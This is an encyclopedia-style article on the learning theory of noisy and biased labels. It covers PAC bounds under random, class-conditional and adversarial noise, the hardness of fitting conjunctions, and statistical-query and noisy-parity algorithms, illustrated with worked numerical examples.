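# Statistical learning theory of training on noisy and biased labels

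## What noisy and biased labels are, and what it means to recover the target

In supervised learning, a program takes examples paired with answers and produces a rule for answering new ones. The answers, or labels, come from people, old records or other software, and some of them are wrong. For example, a hospital archive might list a healthy patient under pneumonia, or a contractor labeling thousands of pictures might mark a wolf as a dog. The theory of label noise is about what a program can still learn from such labels when its answers are judged against the truth. It grew out of the computational learning theory of the 1980s, and an early result was that enough data can make up for errors that occur at random.

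When errors are scattered thinly and at random, the correct label remains the most common one for every kind of item. But errors can also concentrate on one kind of item until the wrong label outnumbers the correct one there. From the labels alone, a learner cannot distinguish this second case from one in which the labels are accurate and the majority label is the correct one.

### Items, labels and the target

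An item x is anything that needs a label, such as an image, a question, or a pair of answers to compare. It has a true label Y, but the learner receives a noisy label Ỹ. The flip rate ρ is the probability that the two labels differ. With two classes, coded 1 and 0, the clean posterior η(x) is the probability that Y = 1 given x, and the noisy posterior η̃(x) is the probability that Ỹ = 1 given x. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) fully describes a noise problem using only these two functions and the distribution of items.

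The clean posterior can lie between 0 and 1 because an item may not contain enough information to determine its true label. For example, a dark photograph might have a 90% chance of showing a wolf and a 10% chance of showing a husky. The target, which textbooks call the Bayes classifier, picks the more likely true class for each item. No classifier has a lower error rate on true labels, but the target still errs on 10% of such photographs because it labels them all "wolf". A classifier's risk is its expected error rate on true labels, and its excess risk is its risk minus the target's. If the target errs on 4% of items and a trained classifier errs on 7%, its excess risk is 3 percentage points. A method recovers the target if its excess risk goes to zero as the data grow, and such a method is called consistent.

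The learner cannot compute risk, since it has neither the true labels nor the full population of items. The standard substitute is empirical risk minimization, which fixes a class of candidate classifiers in advance and chooses the one that makes the fewest errors on the training labels. This works only if the class is not too rich. A class containing every possible rule includes one that reproduces the training labels, mistakes included, and labels everything else arbitrarily. Theorists measure the richness of a class by its capacity, which for a finite class is the number of classifiers in it. For an infinite class, the usual measure is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of items that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "1 if the temperature is above some cutoff" have VC dimension 1, and rules that divide a plane with a straight line have VC dimension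 3.

Capacity determines the sample size, the number of labeled items that the learner needs. Suppose the labels are all correct, the training items are independent draws from the population on which the classifier will later work, and one of N candidates is perfect. Then

n ≥ ln(N/δ) / ε

examples are enough for empirical risk minimization to reach a risk of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates, an error of 5% and a confidence of 95%, that comes to 337 examples. A thousand times as many candidates raise it only to 475, because N enters through its logarithm. A guarantee of this form is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, and most of the theory of noisy labels consists of asking what becomes of it when Ỹ replaces Y.

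### How labels go wrong

The effect of label noise depends on what the flip rate can vary with. In the simplest model, uniform noise, every label flips with the same probability ρ, regardless of the item or its class. A clerk who occasionally hits the wrong key when typing in survey forms produces roughly this kind of noise. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026), a survey of the two-class theory, requires ρ to be below 1/2, because at 1/2 the labels carry no information about the true class. When ρ is below 1/2, uniform noise does not change how classifiers rank by expected error.

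Class-conditional noise lets the flip rate differ between the true classes. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, give the example of annotators who take wolves for huskies at a steady rate, whatever the background or camera angle. A transition matrix T records such habits. Its entry in row i and column j, as *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) defines it, is the probability that an item of true class i receives the label j. With invented numbers:

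| | Label reads "wolf" | Label reads "husky" |
|---|---|---|
| **True wolf** | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| **True husky** | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Each row adds up to 1. Write ρ₊ for the rate at which wolves (class 1) become huskies, here 0.3, and ρ₋ for the reverse rate, here 0.1. A "wolf" label arises either from a wolf that kept its label or from a husky that lost its own, so

η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₊)·η(x) + ρ₋·(1 − η(x)) = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)·η(x) + ρ₋.

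With the numbers in the table, η̃(x) = 0.6·η(x) + 0.1. An unmistakable wolf gets the label "wolf" 70% of the time, so the majority label is right. A doubtful photograph that shows a wolf with probability 0.6 gets that label only 46% of the time, so the majority label is wrong. Because η(x) = 1/2 corresponds to η̃(x) = 0.4, a learner who knows the table can correct for the noise by moving the cutoff from 1/2 to 0.4. Under uniform noise the two rates are equal, and the cutoff stays at 1/2.

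Under instance-dependent noise, the flip rate can vary with the item, so each x can have its own transition matrix. In Zhu, Zhang and Ren's example, a reader is more likely to mislabel a blurry X-ray than a sharp one. A common restriction, called Massart noise, keeps the flip rate below a fixed bound smaller than 1/2 for every item. If each item has one definite true label, that label is then always the most common one given to it. Without the restriction, the wrong label can be the usual one for some kinds of item, and "biased labels" generally refers to this systematic error.

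In the last model, an opponent causes the errors. For example, a mail service might ask randomly chosen users whether a message is spam, while a spammer secretly controls 5% of the accounts. Messages reach those accounts at random, but the spammer chooses the answers, perhaps based on all earlier answers. Diochnos calls this malicious classification noise. If the spammer could also pick the messages, up to some limit, Diochnos would class this as data poisoning, a separate subject. In stronger versions of the model, the opponent can replace the item as well as its label.

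Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) found evidence against uniform noise in human labeling. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* treats labeling as a measurement and splits its error into three parts: difficulty that belongs to the item, stable habits that belong to the annotator, and momentary slips. They fitted this model to 500 sentence pairs for which four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. Error rates varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale), less between annotators (0.30) and least between labeling rounds (0.22). The odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, but this figure deserves some caution because the ambiguity flag itself came from the pattern of annotations. The study also counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, so a mistake that all four annotators shared would have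 been counted as correct.

Chew and colleagues also raise the more basic difficulty that some questions may not have the single correct label Y that the classical theory assumes. For example, two careful people can give consistent but opposite answers when asked whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive.

### Three separate questions about recovery

"Can one learn from these labels?" runs together a question about information, one about quantity and one about computation.

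The question about information is whether the noisy labels determine the target at all. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it, and the target in the wolf example may not be. Suppose wolves make up a quarter of the animals photographed, and that for each kind of photograph between 10% and 70% of the labels read "wolf", with an average of 25%. One explanation is that the labels are all correct and the photographs are hard to tell apart. Another is that the annotators err at the rates in the table. Both explanations predict the same labels and the same share of wolves, so more labels would not show which is right. But they imply different targets. Where 46% of labels read "wolf", the true probability of a wolf is 0.46 under the first explanation, which makes "husky" the better answer, and 0.6 under the second, which favors "wolf".

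Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, proved that under class-conditional noise with unknown rates, the labels determine the target only when there are two classes of equal size, even if the true class shares are known. That case works because the shifted cutoff equals the overall share of items labeled 1, which anyone can count. But somebody has to know that the true classes are balanced, and this can't be confirmed from the noisy labels.

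The theorem covers only a learner with one label per item and no further knowledge. Learning from noisy labels may still be possible if the learner knows the flip rates, has reason to assume that some items are unmistakable, or collects several labels for each item. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) finds that the last approach requires 2C − 1 labels per item for C classes, or three labels for two classes. Its model treats an item's labels as independent draws, which is a strong assumption when people do the labeling.

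If the labels determine the target, the next question is how many of them a learner needs to get within ε of it. Noise increases this number, steeply as the flip rate nears 1/2, but the number is finite at any flip rate below 1/2.

Finally, even when the labels contain enough information to identify the target, no practical algorithm may be able to find it. The standard example is the parity function, which outputs 1 if an odd number of the yes-or-no attributes in some hidden subset are "yes". With 100 attributes there are 2¹⁰⁰ such rules, or about 10³⁰. By a bound that Diochnos derives, about 91,000 examples with 10% uniform noise are enough for the best-fitting rule to have a risk below 5%, with 95% confidence, but finding that rule by trying each candidate would take about 10³⁰ trials. Diochnos describes efficient learning of parities under random noise as a central open problem, so widely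 believed to be hard that the security of several cryptographic constructions depends on its difficulty.

### Two raters who are each wrong 20% of the time

Suppose two raters mark 1,000 factual claims true or false, and 200 of these are true claims about medicine. The first rater is careless and has a 20% chance of mislabeling each claim, independently each time. The second is careful but knows no medicine, and marks all 200 true medical claims as false while getting the other 800 right. Both kinds of error are slightly exaggerated from an illustration in Chew and colleagues, where a single annotator makes both. That annotator marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true in one session and false in the next, and in both sessions rejects the true claim that a lack of vitamin D can raise the risk of fractures.

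An employer who checks the two raters against an answer key finds about 200 errors from each and rates them equal. The employer then asks each rater to label every claim several times and keeps that rater's majority answer for each claim.

| Labels per claim | Expected errors, careless rater | Errors, rater without medicine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 104 | 200 |
| 5 | 58 | 200 |
| 9 | 20 | 200 |
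| 21 | 1 | 200 |

The first column of errors follows from the binomial distribution. With three labels, the majority is wrong if two or three of them are, which has probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives an upper bound on the majority's error probability of 2·exp(−n(1 − 2ρ)²/2) for n independent labels. The bound holds for any flip rate ρ below 1/2 and shrinks exponentially in n, but it is loose (at n = 21 it gives 46 errors, where the expected number is 1). The second column is constant because every later label repeats the first.

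Spending the money on new claims leads to essentially the same result. If the careless rater labels a million training claims, 80% of the labels are right for every kind of claim. The target disagrees with a fifth of the labels and every other rule disagrees with more, so empirical risk minimization finds the target if the class of candidates contains it. If the other rater labels the million claims, the best-fitting rule calls every true medical claim false. That rule matches the labels perfectly but has an excess risk of 20%, while the target disagrees with a fifth of the labels. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues propose relative signal strength as a measure of how much of the true labels' margin survives in the noisy ones. It is 0.6 on every claim for the careless rater and zero on the true medical claims for the other.

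The usual warning signs therefore point to the wrong rater. The careless rater contradicts earlier answers and leaves the classifier with a 20% training error, while the rater who lacks medical knowledge is perfectly consistent and leaves it with none. Pooling their labels does not help, because if each contributes half, 60% of the labels on true medical claims are still wrong.

Adding raters helps when their errors are independent, which people who design labeling projects can easily assume without noticing. Repeated labeling by one expert reduces careless errors, but not errors caused by a misconception. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) treats such repetition as equivalent to asking a pool of annotators and concludes that it is guaranteed to lower the noise rate, though the paper concedes that real errors may be correlated. *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* (2021) tested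 its formulas for the quality of majority votes in simulation. When the workers differed in accuracy, the share of correct results stayed within 0.006 of the predicted 0.964. When votes tended to copy the previous vote, the predictions became unreliable. The paper advises hiding earlier votes from later voters, which prevents copying but doesn't correct a misconception the voters already had.

The second rater's errors can be detected only with information from outside the labels. A doctor who checks 50 of the claims at random will find about 10 wrong labels, all on medical claims, which reveals the pattern. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) shows why such outside information is needed in general. When the flip rate may depend on both the item and its label, the worst-case risk of any method that uses only noisy labels has a lower bound proportional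 to the noise level, and a larger sample does not reduce that bound.

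## From 1984: random flips and corruption chosen by an adversary

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced the PAC guarantee for correct labels in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), where he asked which rules a machine can learn from examples in a feasible number of steps when the items come from a distribution it does not know.

Valiant uses an urn of marbles to explain why a learner can succeed without knowing the distribution. Suppose the urn holds S types of marble in unknown proportions. After at most 2 × 100 × (S + ln 100) draws, there is a probability above 99% that the types not yet seen make up less than 1% of the urn. For ten types that is 2,921 draws, whatever the proportions. The learner may miss some rare types, but they will be just as rare when the rule is in use, so missing them causes few errors.

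Methods built for this model rely on every label being correct. Suppose the rule to be learned is "an applicant is eligible if conditions A, C and F all hold". A simple method starts with every possible condition and removes each one that some applicant labeled "eligible" fails to meet. A single ineligible applicant mislabeled "eligible" can make it remove a condition that belongs in the rule, and no later example will restore it.

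The general method for a finite class of N candidate rules is to pick any rule that agrees with all the examples, and it has the same weakness. It works with correct labels because the probability that a rule with risk above ε agrees with n random examples is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). Setting n = ln(N/δ)/ε makes e^(−εn) equal to δ/N, so the chance that any candidate with risk above ε agrees with all the examples is at most δ. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) pointed out that one wrong label may be enough to leave no rule that agrees with every example.

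### Why random flips preserve the ranking

Angluin and Laird imagined a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers by sight. During training, officers search every traveler and record whether each was smuggling. They sometimes miss a hidden package or blame an innocent traveler for one that someone else planted. Angluin and Laird modeled these errors as uniform noise with flip rate ρ.

Angluin and Laird replaced the demand for perfect agreement with empirical risk minimization. Whether this works depends on how often a rule with a true error rate R disagrees with noisy labels. There are two ways for a disagreement to arise. Either the label is correct and the rule is wrong, which has probability (1 − ρ)R, or the label is flipped and the rule is right, which has probability ρ(1 − R). Adding the two gives

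noisy error = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × true error.

If ρ is below 1/2, the factor 1 − 2ρ is positive, and a rule with a lower true error also has a lower noisy error. With 20% of the labels flipped, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of them, a rule that errs on 5% of items disagrees with 23%, and a rule no better than a coin toss disagrees with 50%. The noise raises error rates that are below 50% and narrows the gaps between them, but it doesn't change their order. Diochnos adds that this holds even if no rule in the class is perfect.

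Above ρ = 1/2 the order reverses, so the opposite of the correct rule fits the labels best. A learner who does not know whether the flip rate is above or below 1/2 generally cannot choose between a rule and its opposite.

### How many noisy labels are enough

The ranking holds for expected error rates, but a learner sees only a sample. The streamlined proof that Diochnos gives of Angluin and Laird's sample bound works by making the sample large enough that chance can't overturn the ranking.

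We assume that one of the N candidates is perfect, and call a candidate bad if its true error is at least ε. The perfect rule has an expected disagreement rate of ρ, and every bad rule has an expected rate of at least ρ + ε(1 − 2ρ). If each candidate's observed rate differs from its expected rate by less than ε(1 − 2ρ)/2, the perfect rule has a lower observed rate than every bad rule. Empirical risk minimization then picks a rule with true error below ε, though not necessarily the perfect one.

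Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expectation, limits the chance that one candidate's observed rate is off by ξ or more to 2·exp(−2nξ²). With ξ equal to half the gap, this is 2·exp(−nε²(1 − 2ρ)²/2). The chance that at least one of N candidates is off is at most N times as large. Requiring the total to be at most δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2ρ)²).

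For a million candidates, with ε and δ both 0.05, the theorem gives the numbers in the fourth column below.

| Flip rate ρ | Noisy error, perfect rule | Noisy error, rule with 5% true error | Labels by the theorem | Labels by a finer count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 14% | 21,900 | 1,230 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 23% | 38,900 | 2,040 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 41% | 350,000 | 17,000 |

Doubling the flip rate from 0.2 to 0.4 multiplies the sample size by nine, because the gap shrinks to a third and the sample size grows with the inverse square of the gap. For an infinite class, a term based on the VC dimension replaces ln N.

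These figures overstate how many extra examples noise requires. With correct labels, the same task required only 337 examples, but the formula gives 14,000 even at ρ = 0. Most of the jump therefore comes from the method of proof, which estimates every candidate's error rate separately and so needs a number of examples that grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Angluin and Laird report that Laird had already found a better bound that grows only with 1/ε.

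The saving comes from comparing each bad rule directly with the perfect one. Only items on which the two rules differ affect the comparison, and on each of those the label favors the perfect rule with probability 1 − ρ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a bad rule matches or beats the perfect one over k such items with a probability of at most exp(−k(1 − 2ρ)²/2). Averaging over the random number k and summing over the candidates gives a requirement of

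n ≥ ln(N/δ) / (ε(1 − exp(−(1 − 2ρ)²/2))),

which is the source of the last column. When ρ is close to 1/2, the cost still grows with 1/(1 − 2ρ)², so noise remains expensive there under either count.

Both counts assume that every item has the same flip rate. Angluin and Laird show that an average flip rate below one half is not enough, using two truly positive items, a and b. Item a makes up 10% of the draws and its label is wrong 60% of the time, while b makes up 90% and its label is wrong 48% of the time. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. The rule that calls a negative disagrees with only 47.2%, since it matches the majority label on a. Empirical risk minimization therefore settles on this second rule, which has a true error of 10%, and more data make that choice more certain.

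The theorem counts labels and leaves aside the computing time needed to find the best-fitting rule, which can be prohibitive even for simple classes.

### Choosing a sample size without knowing the flip rate

The number of labels the learner needs depends on ρ. Angluin and Laird first assume that the learner is given an upper bound ρ_b, with ρ ≤ ρ_b < 1/2. Using ρ_b in place of ρ in the formula never reduces the sample size, so the guarantee still holds. But a loose bound makes the learner collect more labels than necessary. If ρ is 10% and ρ_b is 40%, the learner would collect 350,000 labels when 21,900 would be enough.

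The learner can also estimate a bound from the labels themselves. The perfect rule's expected disagreement rate is exactly ρ, and no other rule has a lower one, so the lowest observed rate in a large sample is close to the flip rate. But how large the sample must be depends on how close ρ is to 1/2, which is the very thing the learner does not know. Angluin and Laird therefore have the learner guess and check. The guesses are 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, each halving the distance to 1/2. In round r the learner draws a fresh sample of

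2^(2r+3) · ln(N·2^(r+1)/δ)

labels (in Diochnos's version), finds the lowest disagreement rate, and accepts the guess if that rate is below the guess by more than 2^(−(r+2)).

For the million candidates, the first round uses about 580 labels and accepts 1/4 if the best rule disagrees with fewer than 12.5% of them. The second uses about 2,420 and accepts 3/8 if the lowest disagreement rate is below 31.25%. If the flip rate is 0.2 and the lowest disagreement rate in each round is near that, the learner rejects 1/4 and accepts 3/8 after using about 3,000 labels.

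That is small next to the main sample, but the coarse guess makes the main sample larger. With a bound of 0.375 in place of the true 0.2, the theorem's requirement rises from 38,900 labels to about 224,000. Diochnos proves that, when the estimates are accurate, the distance from the accepted bound to 1/2 is at least a quarter of the distance from the true rate ρ to 1/2. Since the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the bound's distance from 1/2, not knowing the flip rate multiplies the main sample by at most 16, however close ρ is to 1/2.

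The procedure measures noise only if the noise is uniform and a perfect rule is among the candidates. Without a perfect rule, the lowest disagreement rate includes the best rule's own errors and overstates ρ. Systematic error has the opposite effect. The rater who marks every true medical claim as false produces labels that some wrong rule matches perfectly. If that rule is in the class, the lowest rate is zero, so the learner accepts 1/4 in the first round and then chooses the wrong rule without any sign of a mistake.

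### When an adversary writes whole examples

In 1985, before theorists studied random flips, Valiant considered a harsher kind of error, now called malicious noise. Each example is drawn and labelled correctly with probability 1 − ρ. Otherwise an adversary supplies it and may choose both the item and the label. Valiant suspected that learning would be possible only at very low error rates. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, confirmed this for an adversary who has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of items and the learner's internal state. They thought it justified to assume such a powerful adversary because data can become "badly mangled by highly unpredictable forces", for example when hardware fails.

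They proved that no learner can guarantee a true error below ε for every distribution of items if the share of corrupted examples is ε/(1 + ε) or more. The original proof uses four items and separate sources of positive and negative examples. Diochnos simplifies it to use two items and one source.

Suppose that 95% of the messages reaching a mail service are newsletters and 5% are invoices. Two rules are in contention. Both accept newsletters, but rule A accepts invoices and rule B blocks them as spam. The service wants a true error strictly below 5%, so it must get the invoices right. The adversary has one trick, which is to submit an invoice with the wrong label whenever an opportunity arises. With ε = 0.05, the critical share is 0.05/1.05, or 1 in 21. Out of 2,100 reports, the service can expect the following:

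| Report | If rule A is correct | If rule B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter, "not spam" | 1,900 honest | 1,900 honest |
| Invoice, "not spam" | 100 honest | 100 forged |
| Invoice, "spam" | 100 forged | 100 honest |

The two columns are identical, and so are the probabilities that generate them. A learner that picks rule A with 95% probability when A is correct will therefore also pick A with 95% probability when B is correct, and whenever it does, it will be wrong about every invoice. Increasing the number of reports from two thousand to two million would not help. If the adversary controls more than 1 example in 21, it can submit honest reports with the excess and produce the same table.

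This type of proof, known as the method of induced distributions, shows a failure of identification, in which two different truths lead to the same data. Kearns and Li say that in practice, 90% accuracy requires less than about 10% error in the data. The limit is also of the right order, because they prove that if the corrupted share is below ε/4, a rule that nearly minimizes disagreements on a large enough sample has an error below ε with high probability. For a target error of 5%, corruption below 1.25% is tolerable and 4.8% is not.

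A learner can tolerate 40% random flips but not 4.8% forged examples, because the forger can concentrate them. Flipping 4.8% of labels at random would leave about 95% of the labels on invoices correct. The forger instead puts the entire 4.8% on invoices, which are rare in the honest data, and so brings their labels to an even split. The theorem is this severe partly because it requires the learner to cope with every distribution, including one with a rare and disputed kind of item. If invoices made up 20% of the mail, the forger would need to corrupt one in six examples to achieve the same effect.

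Kearns and Li also found that learners lose most of their tolerance for random flips if they see only positive examples. With noise, a negative item sometimes appears among the positives. The learner can't tell whether an unusual item is a rare positive or a mislabeled negative, because it has no negative examples for comparison. When the rule requires some combination of 100 yes-or-no attributes and the target error is 5%, the learner can tolerate a flip rate of at most about 0.05% if it knows only an upper bound on the noise. A learner that sees both kinds of example can tolerate any rate below 50%.

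### An adversary who can only change labels

Under malicious noise, the adversary controls both the item and its label. Sloan studied an adversary who controls only the label, like the spammer who secretly controls some of a mail service's randomly chosen raters. With probability ρ, this adversary gets a chance to set an item's label, which it may decline. Sloan proved that if a perfect rule is among the candidates, a sample large enough to handle random flips at rate ρ is also large enough to handle this adversary.

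Diochnos gives the full proof, which starts from a sample in which every opportunity has led to a flip. This is exactly random noise, so in a large enough sample the perfect rule probably has fewer disagreements with the labels than any bad rule. The adversary's sample is the same except that some flips have been undone. Each undone flip removes one disagreement from the perfect rule's count. A bad rule also loses one if it is right about the item, which leaves the perfect rule's lead unchanged, but gains one if it is wrong, which increases the lead by two.

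For example, with 38,900 labels and ρ = 0.2, the perfect rule disagrees with about 7,780 labels and a bad rule with a 5% true error disagrees with about 8,950, so the perfect rule leads by 1,170. Suppose the adversary declines 1,000 opportunities to flip a label, and the bad rule errs on 50 of those items. The perfect rule drops to 6,780 disagreements and the bad rule to 8,050, so the lead rises to 1,270. The argument holds for every sequence of decisions, so the adversary does the most damage by always flipping. Diochnos notes the paradox that "malicious" label noise generally contains fewer wrong labels than random noise at the same rate.

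The condition that a perfect rule is available matters more here than it did for random flips. Suppose the best candidate errs on 10% of items and a second candidate errs on a different 12%. Random flips would preserve their order, but an adversary with ρ = 0.2 can choose to flip labels only on the second candidate's 12%. The best candidate then disagrees with 10% + 0.2 × 12% = 12.4% of the labels and the second with 0.8 × 12% = 9.6%, so empirical risk minimization picks the worse rule. Few real classes of rules contain a perfect one, which limits the practical use of Sloan's theorem.

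### Choosing which labels to change

In both of these models, the adversary may act only at randomly chosen times. Bshouty and colleagues removed this restriction in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, letting the adversary see the whole sample before choosing which examples to corrupt. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), Blanc and colleagues showed that the answer depends on whether the learner must handle every distribution of items or only a particular one. Diochnos classes such attacks as poisoning and gives an example that changes only the labels.

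The example uses symmetric Boolean functions, which depend only on how many of an item's yes-or-no attributes are "yes". A symmetric function of 100 attributes is a list of 101 answers, one for each possible count from 0 to 100. Empirical risk minimization is easy for this class because the learner can group the examples by count and take the majority label in each group.

If all combinations of attributes are equally likely, about 5.8% of items have exactly 54 attributes that are "yes". In a sample of 100,000, the adversary needs to relabel just over half of these roughly 5,800 items, or about 2,900. Most labels in that group are then wrong, so the learned rule errs on 5.8% of all items even though only 2.9% of the labels are false. Angluin and Laird's bound implies that 92,100 labels are enough for this class to reach an error below 5% when a random 10% of labels are wrong. The same sample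 can therefore tolerate 10,000 random flips but not 2,900 chosen by an adversary. Diochnos shows that with enough attributes, a budget only slightly above ε/2 forces an error of at least ε, because the groups become so small that the adversary can combine them into a set of almost exactly the size it wants.

Sloan's adversary could not do this. If it had the chance to change the labels of a random 2.9% of examples, it could change only about 2.9% of the labels in the group with 54, and the other 97% would still be the majority. To reverse the majority, it would need the chance to change more than half of the labels in that group.

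The damage from adversarial relabeling is also limited if a perfect rule is among the candidates. When the adversary changes a share b of the labels, the perfect rule disagrees with at most a share b of them, while a rule that errs on a share e of the sampled items disagrees with at least e − b. Empirical risk minimization can select the second rule only if e − b is no larger than b, so its error rate is at most 2b, apart from sampling error. The symmetric functions come close to this worst case, and a better learning algorithm could not avoid it, because if the adversary makes the labels in the group with 54 split evenly, the data look the same whichever answer is correct there.

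## From 1993: efficient algorithms, and error rates that rise on hard items

Angluin and Laird's bound guarantees that, in a large enough sample, the rule with the fewest disagreements is accurate, but the learner still has to find that rule. A computer can check a million candidates one by one, but not the 2¹⁰⁰ candidates for an eligibility rule that may include any combination of 100 conditions. Learning theorists therefore call an algorithm efficient only if its running time grows at most polynomially with the number of attributes and 1/ε.

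### Why the best-fitting rule can be hard to find

Angluin and Laird proved that minimizing disagreements is NP-hard even for conjunctions, which are rules of the form "A, C and F must all hold". A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Diochnos gives the full proof, which converts a known hard problem into a set of labeled examples.

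In the puzzle, called vertex cover, a building has n junctions joined by corridors, and the task is to use as few guards as possible, posted at junctions, so that every corridor has a guard on at least one end. The corresponding learning problem has one condition for each junction. For each junction, there is one eligible applicant who fails only that junction's condition. For each corridor, there are n + 1 identical ineligible applicants who fail only the conditions of the two junctions at its ends.

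The conditions that a rule includes now correspond to a choice of guard posts. Each included condition adds one disagreement, because the rule rejects the eligible applicant who fails it. Each unguarded corridor adds n + 1 disagreements, because the rule accepts all the copies of the corresponding ineligible applicant. Adding a post to guard an unguarded corridor therefore always reduces the total, so the best-fitting rule gives a smallest set of posts that guards every corridor. With four junctions in a square, there are 4 eligible and 20 ineligible applicants. The rule "1 and 3 must hold" guards all four corridors and disagrees with 2 labels, while "1 must hold" leaves two corridors unguarded and disagrees with 11.

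Until recently, many researchers also assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that NP-hard problems such as 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, take time exponential in the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it, a day after OpenAI announced a similar algorithm. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The practical outlook for learners is therefore unchanged, and a polynomial-time method for fitting conjunctions would still require P = NP.

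But the proof uses contrived examples with arbitrary labels, and it concerns algorithms that must return the best-fitting rule. When labels come from a true conjunction and are flipped at random, the learner can accept any rule with a true error below ε. Diochnos describes an efficient algorithm for this task. It eliminates conditions, as the method for correct labels does, but it decides from frequencies in a large sample instead of from single examples. A condition that almost nobody fails can stay, because it does little harm. The hard part is estimating how often truly eligible applicants fail a condition when some labels are wrong.

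### Statistical queries

In 1993 Michael Kearns turned this kind of reasoning into a general method. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* describes it as a restricted interface between an algorithm and its data. The algorithm has no access to individual labeled examples and can only submit statistical queries, each consisting of a property Q of a labeled example and a tolerance τ. The reply is the probability that Q holds for a random, correctly labeled example, accurate to within τ. For example, Q might be that an applicant fails condition A and is eligible. With correct labels, averaging over roughly 1/τ² examples gives the reply.

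With noisy labels, the reply needs a correction. Let P be the probability that Q holds under the true labels, and P̃ the probability under the noisy ones. A label is correct with probability 1 − ρ and reversed with probability ρ, so

P̃ = (1 − ρ)·P + ρ·P′,

where P′ is the probability that Q would hold if every true label were reversed. Each item has only two possible labels, so P + P′ equals the probability that Q holds with the label 1 plus the probability that it holds with the label 0. Call this sum S. The learner can estimate S from the items alone, because it does not depend on which label is true. Replacing P′ with S − P and solving for P gives

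P = (P̃ − ρS) / (1 − 2ρ).

Suppose that 30% of applicants fail condition A and that 20% of labels flip. Q holds only when an applicant fails A and is labeled "eligible", so S is 30%. If A belongs to the rule, nobody who fails it is eligible, so P is zero and P̃ is 6%. If A is irrelevant and a third of those who fail it are eligible, P is 10% and P̃ is 12%. The formula gives the correct P in both cases.

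Any algorithm that relies only on statistical queries therefore tolerates uniform noise, because the learner can correct each reply and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Dividing by 1 − 2ρ magnifies sampling error, so the sample must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ρ)², as it does for empirical risk minimization. A learner who does not know ρ can run the algorithm with several guesses and keep the rule that disagrees least with fresh noisy labels. According to Blum and colleagues, researchers had only a few provably noise-tolerant algorithms before Kearns's model, and later found that they could express many existing algorithms as query algorithms.

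For conjunctions of up to 100 conditions and a target error of 5%, the learner can ask one query per condition with a tolerance of 0.00025 and remove every condition whose reply exceeds 0.00025. The conditions in the true rule survive, because their P is zero. Any other surviving condition wrongly excludes at most 0.05% of applicants, so even 100 of them would exclude at most 5%. With 20% flips and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 184 million labels are enough, while the theorem for empirical risk minimization requires only about 162,000. The query learner uses more labels, but it computes 100 averages instead of searching through 2¹⁰⁰ rules.

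### Parity, with and without noise

Parity functions, which output 1 if an odd number of the attributes in a hidden subset are "yes", are easy to learn from correct labels. With "yes" written as 1 and "no" as 0, each example gives a linear equation, modulo 2, whose unknowns record which attributes belong to the subset. With 100 attributes, 100 linearly independent examples determine the subset, and a computer can solve the equations almost instantly by Gaussian elimination, which adds equations until each contains a single unknown.

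Statistical queries are nearly useless for this problem. If all combinations of attributes are equally likely, any two parity functions agree on exactly half of the items. The reply to any query is therefore nearly the same for almost all of them, so it rules out very few candidates. Blum and colleagues cite a theorem about classes that contain D rules, any two of which are almost uncorrelated. For such a class, an algorithm must ask at least ½·D^(1/3) queries or use a tolerance as small as the inverse of that number to do even slightly better than guessing. For parities on 1,000 attributes, the number is about 10¹⁰⁰. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the failure to averaging, which can hide exact constraints that individual examples contain.

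Noise also defeats Gaussian elimination, because adding equations adds their errors. Blum and colleagues show that the sum of s noisy labels is correct with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2ρ)^s.

When 10% of labels are flipped, a single label is right 90% of the time, a sum of 16 labels 51.4% of the time, and a sum of 50 labels 50.0007% of the time. Elimination on 100 attributes typically sums together about 50 examples to solve for each unknown, which leaves almost no usable signal.

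The algorithm of Blum and colleagues uses a much larger sample so that it can form shorter sums. With 100 attributes split into five blocks of 20, it works as follows:

1. Draw 5 × 2²⁰ examples, or about 5.2 million, and group them by the values in their last block.
2. In each group, add one example to all the others and then discard it. The others now have only zeros in that block.
3. Do the same for the next three blocks. Each round discards at most 2²⁰ examples and doubles the number of original labels in each sum, so after four rounds at least a million examples remain, each the sum of 16 original ones.
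4. Look for an example whose only 1 is in the first attribute. There is about a 63% chance of finding one. Its label indicates whether the first attribute belongs to the hidden subset, and is right 51.4% of the time.
5. Repeat with new examples and take the majority answer. About 19,000 successful repetitions are enough, and rotating the attributes settles the other 99.

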